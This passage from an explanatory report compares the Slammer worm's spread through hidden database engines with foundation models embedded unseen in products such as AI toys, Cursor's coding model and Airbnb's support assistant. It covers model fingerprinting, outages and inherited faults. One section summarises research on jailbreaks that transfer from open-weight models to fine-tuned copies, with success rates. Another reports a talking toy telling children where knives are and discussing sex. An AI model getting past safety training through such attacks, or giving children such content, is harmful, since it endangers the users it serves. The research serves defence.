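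The commission blamed FirstEnergy for the delay. It told CBS News that the company had only recently acknowledged what the worm had done, and Chiramal said, "We heard about it through the grapevine." Poulsen, however, reported that a private advisory had circulated in the industry in March and that a FirstEnergy official had e-mailed the commission in April, more than four months before the commission warned other plants. Another spokesman told Poulsen that FirstEnergy had handed the matter over when its investigations were complete.

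Diaz wrote that FirstEnergy had not violated any requirement. Markey argued that if a worm could enter a nuclear plant through a connection that bypassed the firewall, and disable its monitoring systems, without anyone breaking a rule, the rules were probably inadequate. Chris Wysopal, who had compiled one of the first lists of products with MSDE, similarly told CBS News that the guidelines "must be totally wrong". In his reply, Diaz said the commission had tested the computer security of four nuclear plants, partly by trying to break in, and was writing guidelines with the industry's trade association. Markey wanted to know whether those guidelines would be binding.

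He also asked whether the commission would require plants to route every connection through a firewall and install patches promptly. Either measure would have kept the worm out of Davis-Besse. He did not ask for a list of the software at each plant, and nothing in the notice would have prompted him to.

### The disruptions by cause

| Organisation | What failed | Most likely cause | Did the owner know about the engine? |
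|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | Hospital network and patient tracking | Infected embedded copies on desktops | Not stated, probably not |
| FleetBank | Small parts of the network | Infected embedded copies | Not stated |
| First Data | Details not given; perhaps online card accounts at Bank One | Infected MSDE on workstations | Not stated |
| Bank of America | Most of 13,000 cash machines, online banking, call centres | Infected servers and the congestion they caused | Knew of SQL Server; nothing on MSDE |
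| Continental Airlines | Ticketing, kiosks, website | Congestion, perhaps with infected servers | Not stated |
| Emergency centre near Seattle | Computers used by dispatchers | Unknown | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Internal network | Infected servers and desktops | Yes, for the servers |
| Davis-Besse | Safety display and plant process computer | Congestion from infected servers | Not stated; engineers did not know of the patch |

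The three failures in the popular account are all in the lower part of the table, which lists disruptions for which no source mentions an embedded copy. The disruptions that people traced to MSDE are less famous, and only the one at Beth Israel Deaconess is known to have interrupted work as serious as patient care.

Hidden copies may still have played a part in the other disruptions. A company that had just found an unknown database server on its network had little reason to announce it, and a spokesperson two days after the outbreak might not have known about it. But a company that had merely been slow to patch also had little reason to admit it, so silence is not evidence for either explanation.

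### How much of the outbreak embedded copies carried

Nobody measured what share of the infected machines ran embedded copies, and the network telescope data cannot show it.

Cooper found MSDE at half of TruSecure's clients. This is often the closest available figure, but it counts companies rather than infections. A client with MSDE on one well-protected laptop counted as much as one with a thousand vulnerable desktops.

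Ray based his claim that most victims ran MSDE on the length of the SQLSecurity.com list. Estimating infections from that list would also require knowing how many vulnerable copies of each product the worm could reach. If 200 products each accounted for 100 of the 75,000 infected machines, embedded copies would make up 20,000, and SQL Server 2000 alone could account for the other 55,000. If the same 200 products each accounted for 300 machines, embedded copies would make up 60,000.

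Willison (2003) makes the same claim in *SQL slammer analysed*, a short blog post published three weeks after the outbreak. According to Willison, an analysis by Robert Graham confirmed that the embedded engine had caused most of the infections. Graham was chief technology officer of ISS, and two of that company's security products were on Wysopal's list, so he was well placed to know about embedded copies. But his view and Ray's are not independent, because Ray wrote that Graham's analysis and their discussions had prompted his paper.

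Willison added that MSDE was far less likely than SQL Server to be patched or behind a firewall. The history of the patch supports the claim about patching. The claim about firewalls is less certain, because a company's desktops were usually behind its firewall, whereas some database servers had to be reachable from the internet. But a desktop at home, at a university or in a small office might have had no firewall, so whether the claim is right depends on where most of the embedded copies were.

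Sales figures also do not show whether the infected machines ran the full product or MSDE. Microsoft told AP that it had sold a million copies of SQL Server 2000. The researchers counted 75,000 infected machines, less than 8 percent of that number. According to Krebs, an industry warning centre estimated at least 160,000 infections, which would still be only 16 percent. Careless owners of the full product could therefore account for every infection. But Berinato wrote of millions of client machines with the engine, and a small fraction of those could also account for every infection.

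The timing of the infections is some evidence that copies unknown to their owners were involved. Administrators had patched many servers by Monday, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Group Estimates Slammer Damage at 1 Billion* (2003) linked that day's new infections to MSDE, which came with many desktop applications. That is plausible, but not every infected desktop had an embedded copy. At Hayden's company, the infected laptops had the full SQL Server or its tools and belonged to database administrators, who may well have brought them back to the office on Monday.

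The researchers' thirty-minute count also ended long before Monday. The worm might have reached desktops inside a hospital or bank hours later through a colleague's laptop or a partner's connection. If a firewall blocked their outgoing packets, no network telescope would have detected them. Embedded copies could therefore have been a minority of the 75,000 infected machines and still have caused much of the trouble inside companies that had patched their servers.

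To find the real share, each organisation would have had to record which product had installed the engine on each infected machine. Hayden's employer did something like this and found no infected copies of MSDE, while Beth Israel Deaconess traced its infection to MSDE on desktops. Two organisations are too few to settle the question, and most others had no reason to keep such a record once they had removed the worm.

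## How foundation models come to sit unseen inside products

In 2003, an owner who suspected a hidden copy of MSDE could search for it, because the engine was installed on their computer. A foundation model inside a product usually runs on someone else's computers. The owner sees the product and its answers, and what else they can learn depends on how the vendor obtained the model.

| How the model got into the product | Where it usually runs | What the owner can see | Who can name the model |
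|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor sends requests to a hosted model | Computers of the model maker or a cloud company | The vendor's name, perhaps a list of companies that receive data | The vendor |
| The vendor alters an open-weight model and renames it | Computers the vendor owns or rents | The new name | The vendor, perhaps its hosting company |
| The vendor buys a service that contains a model | The service supplier's computers | The vendor's name, perhaps the supplier's | The supplier, and the vendor if it asks |
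| A developer trains a model on another model's answers | Anywhere | The new model's name | The developer |

### A hosted model behind a product

A vendor that wants to use a hosted model opens an account with the model maker and receives a key, a secret code that identifies the account. The product sends each user's words, along with the vendor's instructions, to the model maker's API, a connection through which programs exchange requests and answers. The product then displays the model's reply or reads it aloud. If the requests go through the vendor's servers first, an administrator monitoring the owner's network sees traffic to the vendor but none to the model maker.

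The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tried to work out which AI models were inside four talking toys it bought in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported how much each company disclosed. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma ran OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and let users switch to other models on a website. The seller of Robot MINI advertised ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, but the toy could not stay online long enough for a full test. Curio, which made a talking rocket called Grok, mentioned OpenAI and the AI company Perplexity only in its fine print, as companies that might receive a child's data. It did not make clear which models the toy used. For Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, neither the packaging nor the product page named a model.

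FoloToy's bear, Kumma, told the testers where to find knives and matches, and talked at length about sex. When the group asked OpenAI about such products, the company said that its usage policies require developers to keep minors safe, and that it gave developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. Within days of the group's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking the policies (OPB, *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025). FoloToy took Kumma off sale, but the bear was back on sale by 12 December, when *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) covered a second round of tests.

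That round included the Smart AI Bunny, which its maker, Alilo, advertised as using GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, and was looking into whether the company was using its API. Alilo did not answer questions. It may have bought access through another company, opened an account under a different name, or advertised a model it did not use. In either of the first two cases, OpenAI's model was answering small children through a toy that OpenAI could not identify.

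The maker of a hosted model should know more about the products that use it than Microsoft knew about those with MSDE, because it can see the requests on its own computers and bill someone for them. But the billing account may not show which product uses the answers. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports what PIRG's testers found when they checked what model makers asked of new developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

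FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI maintained that the company's access was revoked. At least one of those statements is misleading about what was in the toy, and an outsider could not tell which. PIRG also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, although Google prohibits developers from using them in products for minors. Because a famous model helps sell a toy, a seller's claim to use one is weak evidence that the toy does.

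### An open-weight model under a new name

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. A vendor can train the model further on its own data and sell the result under a new name. The US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) warned that such a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin.

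Their investigation covered Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software, and presented it as its own work. The announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays messages and lets its user read them, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

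Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, but by then Fynn's post had spread widely. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot wrote that it was proud to have supplied the foundation, and that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Cursor's customers, however, had not known what was in the product.

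VentureBeat suggested two reasons for the silence. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion as a company that did its own AI research, and a Chinese base model could worry business customers. Cursor also had a reason to want a model that looked independent. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explained that Cursor competed with Anthropic and OpenAI while relying on their models, which limited its freedom to set prices. These are outsiders' guesses about motive, and Cursor called the omission an error.

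Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The figure came from Cursor, which had an interest in a low one. It also measures computing rather than how much of the model's behaviour comes from each company. Cursor's training adjusted Kimi's parameters, so a behaviour or fault in Kimi that this training did not affect could remain in the final model.

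The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) was more open and named the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them at a time. The team had compared candidate models on how well they knew coding, predicted the text of Cursor's own code, and kept track of a changing state. It then trained Kimi on a large dataset, mostly code, and used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. A customer who read the report would have known as much about the model's origin as Fynn did.

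The successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi's published parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which lists the data for Cursor's additional training as undisclosed. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anysphere told the House committees in the autumn that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. By early December SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026), so a customer who remembered the story about Cursor and Kimi now had to connect it to a product with a different name.

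### A service inside a service

A vendor can sell a product without having chosen the model inside it. For example, it may buy a customer support chatbot or a document summarising tool from a supplier that has already built in a model. Telemate.Net's partners would have been in a similar position with MSDE.

A parent who read Curio's fine print would have found Perplexity's name, but Perplexity also builds on other companies' models. In March 2026, Perplexity was one of several companies putting Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Super into their AI agents, according to VentureBeat. Nobody has reported that the model was in Curio's toys. To find out which model the toys used, the parent would have had to ask Curio, which might have had to ask Perplexity, and the answer could have changed by the following month.

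One product can also contain several models. According to Murray and colleagues, a case study published by Google seems to imply that Gemini helped provide the safeguards in Miko's products, while Miko's website described a different toy, Miko Mini, as running "GPT". If both descriptions apply to one toy, one company's model writes the answers and another's checks them. An owner who knew only about the first model wouldn't have a complete list of the models in the toy.

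Airbnb's customers are even further removed from the model. The company uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its customer support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on service providers' computers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises support cases. A guest who asks Airbnb about a refund has no particular reason to think about a model.

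The House committees obtained these details through document requests and briefings. They also examined the delivery company DoorDash, and wrote that neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba would therefore have had no customer record it could use to warn Airbnb of a fault, whereas Microsoft at least had its list of subscribers.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment. In the passages that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse the companies of breaking any law. The committees were mainly concerned about China and argued for an American alternative, so they had reason to stress the danger. Their account of what the companies run is better evidence than their forecasts, because it draws on the companies'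 own documents and written replies.

### A model trained on another model's answers

A developer can also copy much of what a model does without copying its parameters. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong model, stores the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns* puts the number of queries in the tens of thousands. The second model can be smaller and cheaper to run.

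Companies commonly use distillation on their own models. Cursor's researchers, for example, made Composer 2 faster by adding layers that predict several words ahead and training them to reproduce the main model's own predictions. When a company distills another company's model, the origin is hard to trace. The new model has its own parameters and may have a different internal design, so comparing the files would not reveal the source. The database engine did not present this problem, because a vendor could include it only by shipping Microsoft's files.

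In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China wrote that federal investigations had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. Both methods would hide the developer's identity from the model maker. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors in the developers' progress.

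If the agencies are right about Moonshot, Composer 2 may owe some of its behaviour to an American model that neither Cursor nor its customers could identify. But the accusation against the company does not establish that any particular answer from Kimi K2.5 came from another model. Moonshot would have to open its training records to settle that. Without those records, even a vendor that disclosed its base model could not tell customers which other models had influenced it.

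### How much depends on how few

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of about 120 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that a third of the firms' uses of AI came from other companies, up from 17 percent two years earlier. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all the model suppliers that firms named. While 34 percent of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, 46 percent said they understood it only partly. The regulators attributed this lack of understanding largely to the use of models from other companies.

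These figures cover all kinds of AI, and foundation models accounted for only about a sixth of the uses. They probably also understate the concentration, because firms could count only the suppliers they knew about. Two products from different vendors would look like two suppliers even if both sent their requests to the same model. The survey is also two years old, and this market changes quickly.

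On Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026, more than any other family, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission. The site largely relies on uploaders to name the model they started from, so a count based on those entries misses any derivative whose uploader left the field blank. It also misses models that companies altered and kept to themselves, such as Composer 2.

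Like the SQLSecurity.com list of 2003, the number of derivatives doesn't show how much each one is used. Thousands may be experiments that nobody uses, while one in Airbnb's customer support handles tens of thousands of exchanges a day. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees described their three example companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and nobody has published a count of the rest.

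In early 2026, vendors that wanted a large model they could alter had few options. VentureBeat compared Cursor's alternatives. Meta had not released its largest Llama 4 model, Google's Gemma 3 stopped at 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's larger open-weight model used only 5.1 billion parameters at a time, about a sixth as many as Kimi. Nvidia's Nemotron models were only just being released.

Model makers publish little about where their models end up. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored leading companies on what they disclose about their models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the fall partly reflects changes to the questions and the set of companies. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. An owner who wants to know which products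 contain a given model would need the information about use.

### Identifying a model from its answers

If neither the vendor nor the model maker will name the model, an owner can try to identify it from its behaviour, a technique called model fingerprinting. Asking the product which model it uses is unreliable, because the vendor's instructions can give the model a new name, and a model trained on another model's answers may have learned to give the other model's name.

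To identify the model inside a product, a tester starts with a collection of known models and looks for questions that they answer differently. The tester asks each model these questions many times, because most models vary their wording, and under many instructions, because vendors add their own. The tester then converts the answers into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar values, and trains a small program to recognise each model's pattern. Finally, the tester asks the product the same questions and uses the program to see which pattern its answers match.

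Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built such a tool and described it in *LLMmap* (2024). Some of its questions are about the model itself, some invite a refusal, and some are malformed or mix languages. With eight questions, it told 42 language model versions apart with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 2 percent for random guessing. It also worked with different vendor instructions and with products that looked up documents before answering. A second version produces a signature for each model, so a tester can add new models to the collection without retraining the tool.

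Reaching 95 percent accuracy with eight questions is impressive, but a company with 200 AI products would still get the wrong name for about ten of them and not know which ten. The test also assumed that the model was in the collection, and a vendor's altered model usually is not. For Composer 2, it would have been more useful to ask whether the model descended from Kimi.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena addressed that question in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Their test gives the suspected parent and the suspected descendant the same beginnings of sentences and records the next word, or part of a word, that each one produces. It then calculates how often they agree:

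agreement = number of identical next words ÷ number of prompts

Unrelated models also agree quite often, because many sentences have an obvious continuation. The test therefore also measures how often the descendant agrees with a set of unrelated models, and checks whether its agreement with the suspected parent is higher by more than chance would explain. If a product agrees with the suspected parent on 60 percent of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar unrelated model on 50 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the gap is about four and a half times what chance alone would typically produce. The tester would conclude that the product's model is related to the suspected parent.

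The test covered more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. When it named a parent, it was right 90 to 95 percent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships. These rates may not hold for a product like Composer 2, because Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and Cursor trained it much more heavily than a hobbyist trains a small model.

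Commercial products add other obstacles. A vendor can send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so eight answers may come from two or three models and match none of them. The vendor can also change models between tests. Kumma's users could change the model themselves on the website.

A vendor's safeguards can hide much of what would identify the model inside a toy. Miko 3 often answered delicate questions by saying that a grown-up could explain it better, and Curio's rocket often replied "I'm not sure about that". Questions that provoke a refusal are useful for telling models apart, but stock phrases like these reflect the vendor's choices more than the model's behavior. The tester also had to speak to the toys, and Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game. When a researcher asked it to dance, it explained how players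 of that game celebrate. A carefully worded test question could be misheard in the same way.

Some products do not take questions. Airbnb's summarising model, for example, receives support cases and returns summaries, so an outsider cannot give it a test prompt. Distillation can also produce false matches, because a model trained on another model's answers may closely resemble it without containing any of its parameters. Such a match could still be useful to an owner who wants to know which model's behaviour the product has picked up, but it would mislead one who wants to know whose licence or security notices apply.

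Fynn had not needed statistics because the identifier in Cursor's traffic named the model, much as the Resolution Service had given out the engine's version number. Cursor closed that route within days, and an outside tester would then have to rely on the product's answers to identify the model.

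## What a fault in a shared model does to the products built on it

Owners most need to know which model is inside a product when something goes wrong with that model. A hosted model can break down, or customers can lose the right to use it. A modified copy of an open-weight model can have a new name but keep a weakness of the original. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, so an owner who uses one product to check another may get the same wrong answer twice.

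### When a hosted model fails

On 3 September 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The fault disrupted Anthropic's website and the API that other companies' products use. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists several generations of models that failed together.

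The coding tool Cursor was one of the products that used them. In notices preserved in Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026), Cursor attributed errors in its editor, command-line program, cloud agents and automations to "an upstream Anthropic issue". Cursor posted the first notice at 14:17, 51 minutes after Anthropic's, and the last at 16:31. Anthropic said the impact ended at 16:16, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Cursor's engineers could not repair the models, but their customers did not have to install anything. The notices listed only Anthropic's models and warned that some users might see errors, so Cursor did not stop completely.

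Grok, xAI's model, failed the same afternoon. It also failed inside GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, according to Pingoru's *Incident with Grok Copilot AI Model Provider* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex followed at 14:43, and all three companies had restored service by 17:07, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. A business that kept a backup product that ran on another company's model could have lost both.

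There is no evidence of a common cause, and OpenAI blamed its own routing error. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in an incident database, also lists Google's Gemini among the affected chatbots and states that the companies confirmed the outages. But an AI generated the entry's summary, and eWeek reported that Google had not confirmed a widespread outage at the time.

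An outage can also start with one of the model provider's own suppliers. On 3 October 2025 an error at an Anthropic supplier exposed a problem in Anthropic's systems and disrupted Claude from 01:17 to 03:47 UTC, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*. Five Claude models failed in GitHub Copilot during the same hours. GitHub blamed "our upstream provider" and closed its incident at 03:47, so the provider was probably Anthropic. The software company Graebert relayed GitHub's notice on an internal status page. Staff could learn from it that Claude models had failed in Copilot, but not that the trouble had started at one of Anthropic's suppliers.

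Vendors can protect their customers from some of these failures. In September 2025 GitHub moved Claude requests from a provider that was having problems to other providers. Over almost nine hours, only 0.46 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed, and 7.83 percent of those to the older Claude 3.7, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2025). Most users would hardly have noticed. A vendor that had shipped MSDE could not replace the engine on its customers' computers in this way.

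Changing models helps only if the new one does not share the fault. In July 2026, GitHub's customers could avoid errors in Claude Fable 5 by choosing another model, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). The following month, several generations of OpenAI's models failed together in Copilot, according to GitHub's *Elevated rate of errors for OpenAI models provided by Copilot* (2026). Switching from an older OpenAI model to a newer one would not necessarily have helped.

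Most of these records come from coding tools whose customers choose a model by name. IsAIDownNow's *GitHub Copilot problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) shows that when the model MAI Code 2 failed in Copilot for half an hour, GitHub named it and suggested alternatives. Vendors that do not tell customers which model they use have less reason to publish such notices. If the model behind a talking toy failed, most parents would probably blame the toy or their internet connection. The public record shows that one fault can reach many products, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens to owners who do not know about the model.

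The document program Notion is a rare example outside coding. Tokenfeed's *Notion's AI went down. Twelve hours later, so did the discourse* reports that Notion switched off Anthropic's models in June 2026 after failed requests increased, and restored them about twelve hours later. Anthropic described its fault as brief. If this account is accurate, Notion's customers waited much longer than the repair took, because Notion had to decide when to turn the models back on.

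### When a model is withdrawn or changed

A model can also become unavailable without a technical fault. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, which was already in many military and national security systems, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

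The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that the order covered products with "embedded or incidental information technology" and that contractors had to pass the ban on to all their subcontractors. A contractor might therefore have to find out whether a product from a supplier's supplier contained Claude. McCarter & English's *Anthropic ban heralds new era of supply chain risk* quotes Alex Major's advice to contractors: "You can't manage what you haven't found". MSDE owners faced a similar problem in January 2003, but they had ten minutes to deal with it, while the contractors had six months.

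A source close to Palantir, a defence software company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that replacing a model was simple. But Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) described the removal as a major undertaking. An official said staff were already doing some of Claude's work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Both accounts can be right. Connecting a new model may take little time, but people then have to check that the instructions and procedures they wrote for the old one still work.

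An update can cause similar trouble without anyone ordering a change. On 13 January 2026, a configuration error during a model update made an average of 18 percent of Copilot requests fail, and all of them at the peak, according to GitHub (2026). GitHub reversed the change and ended the main outage after 46 minutes. Copilot's users had not installed anything, unlike the companies that lost their accounting program MAS 500 after installing Service Pack 3.

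An update can also work as intended and still break a product. Suppose a clinic's appointment program expects the model to write dates as numbers, and a new version writes the month as a word. The program may then book the wrong day or fail to book the appointment. The vendor can avoid this by staying on the old version, if the model maker still offers it.

Central repair is quick only once the model maker has noticed the fault. IsDown's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that a bug reduced the quality of some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. It affected a small percentage of requests, which rose towards the end of that period. Users who got a poor answer had little reason to suspect a fault rather than an ordinary mistake. However, Anthropic did not need to know which products contained the model in order to release the fix.

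### Weaknesses in altered copies

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot repair the copies that other people have downloaded, and those copies may keep the original model's weaknesses even after further training.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to answer what its safety training should make it refuse. They took eight open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and trained five copies of each on different material, such as programming tasks or school mathematics. For 100 harmful requests, they prepared attacks without access to the copy they would test. An attack counted as successful only if it worked on both the original model and the copy.

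The new attack's average success rate ranged from 62.6 percent for copies of a Llama 2 model to 89 percent for copies of a DeepSeek model. A well-known older method, also prepared on the original models, succeeded 9 to 40 percent of the time. A widely shared jailbreak text that required no knowledge of the original succeeded at most 9 percent of the time. Additional training based on human preferences lowered the new attack's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, and compressing the copies to run on cheaper hardware made little difference.

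Some of this success evidently came from similar weaknesses across many models, since attacks prepared on one model often worked more than 60 percent of the time on copies of a different one. The attacks usually worked best on copies of the same model, which is evidence that copies also inherit weaknesses from their original.

Tan and colleagues also tried six existing defences on copies of four of the models. A filter for unnatural wording stopped none of the successful attacks. Even the best existing defence for each model left success rates of 47 to 67 percent. The researchers' own defence reduced them to between 18 and 31 percent, but it required the vendor to rearrange the original model's parameters before training the copy. A vendor with a finished product would therefore have to retrain its model and send it out. Owners would depend on the vendor for the fix, as they did in 2003 if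 their copy of MSDE had come through merge modules.

These experiments probably overstate the danger to customers of a well-protected product. The models were small, and some were old. None of the six defences was a separate filter that checked the finished answer before the user saw it, though a vendor might add one. An attacker would also need to know or guess which model the product came from, but that is not much protection, since the developer Fynn identified the model behind Cursor's Composer 2 within hours.

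Similar weaknesses carry over in image recognition. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on 352 models that researchers made from 21 families of published models, using four training methods and four sets of images. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports more than 20,000 comparisons. Attackers who knew only the original model's parameters were nearly as successful as attackers with full access to the altered model.

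Further training can also create a weakness that the original model did not have. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined the loss of safety in altered models on Hugging Face, using a main group of 14 small models and ten larger ones for comparison. The selection favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some that people had trained on harmful material or altered to prevent refusals, so the study does not show how common the problem is. The patch the paper proposes can be added without retraining, but someone still has to add it to each copy.

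### Flaws in the model's file

Some faults are in the model's file rather than in its answers. Certain file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model, so an attacker who hides malicious code in such a file could take over the machine that opens it. The SafeTensors format avoids this danger, but copies in older formats still carry the risk until someone converts them.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged for this and other faults. They found 3,757 of them mentioned in the public code of 5,040 software projects. They also found 1,239 applications on Hugging Face's own site that used some of them. In the recurring code patterns they analysed, they found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from or removed anything dangerous from it.

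One flagged model classifies text, such as reviews, by whether the feeling it expresses is positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and other developers had made 24 altered copies, only four of which had moved to the safer format. The warning was on the original model, so a developer who looked only at a copy could miss it.

The numbers do not show how many working products were at risk. Public code that names a model may be an abandoned experiment, and developers used the most frequently mentioned model for automated tests. Of 419 altered copies of flagged models, the database had flagged only 43, although most copies of the text-sorting model had never been scanned. Nguyen and colleagues traced where the models went but did not show that anyone had attacked the applications. Many of the models were also small, specialised programs rather than foundation models. Still, as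 with MSDE, a safer version existed and most of the copies did not have it.

### Models that make the same mistake

Businesses sometimes ask two or more models the same question and trust the answer if the models agree. This works well if the models make different mistakes. If two models both get a question with four possible answers wrong, and each chose its wrong answer at random, they would choose the same one a third of the time.

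*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two large collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and the ratings that 20 models gave to job applicants' CVs. Two related Llama models in the second collection chose the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22 percent of all the questions. This result was more surprising because the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. One may have been derived from the other, or both from a common source, but agreement alone cannot prove it.

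More accurate models also tended to agree more on the questions they got wrong. An owner who replaced two weak products with two strong ones would see fewer mistakes, but the second product might catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Shared mistakes contributed to this gap, but the votes of weaker models may have too.

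At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The study cites this as evidence that the group "knows" the answer, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.75^15). The 87 percent agreement is much better evidence of shared mistakes.

Models may also agree because they prefer the same position in a list of options, such as the first. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adjusted for this when it compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models shared some confident mistakes, but the sample was small and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

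These studies tested models rather than finished products. Two vendors can give the same model different instructions and documents, so their products may answer differently. But if the model gets a rule of law wrong, comparing the two products is unlikely to reveal the error. The 97 percent agreement between the related Llama models suggests that a second product might provide little independent check on the first.

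### How the faults compare with Slammer

| Link in the Slammer case | SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 | Failure of a hosted model | Weakness in open-weight copies | Mistake shared by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault in many products | Every unpatched copy had it | Products using the model fail together, unless vendors reroute requests | Many copies keep it, to differing degrees | Products can share it even if their models have different makers |
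| Owners unaware | Many did not know they had the engine | They notice the failure but may not know its cause | They may not know the model or the weakness | They may take agreement for proof |
| A repair that has to travel | Someone had to patch each copy | The maker repairs its own computers | Each vendor has to change or replace its copy | No single repair exists |
| Harm to bystanders | Infected machines overloaded other people's networks | The customers of a business lose a service | An attacker can misuse a product against others | Several organisations can wrong the same person |

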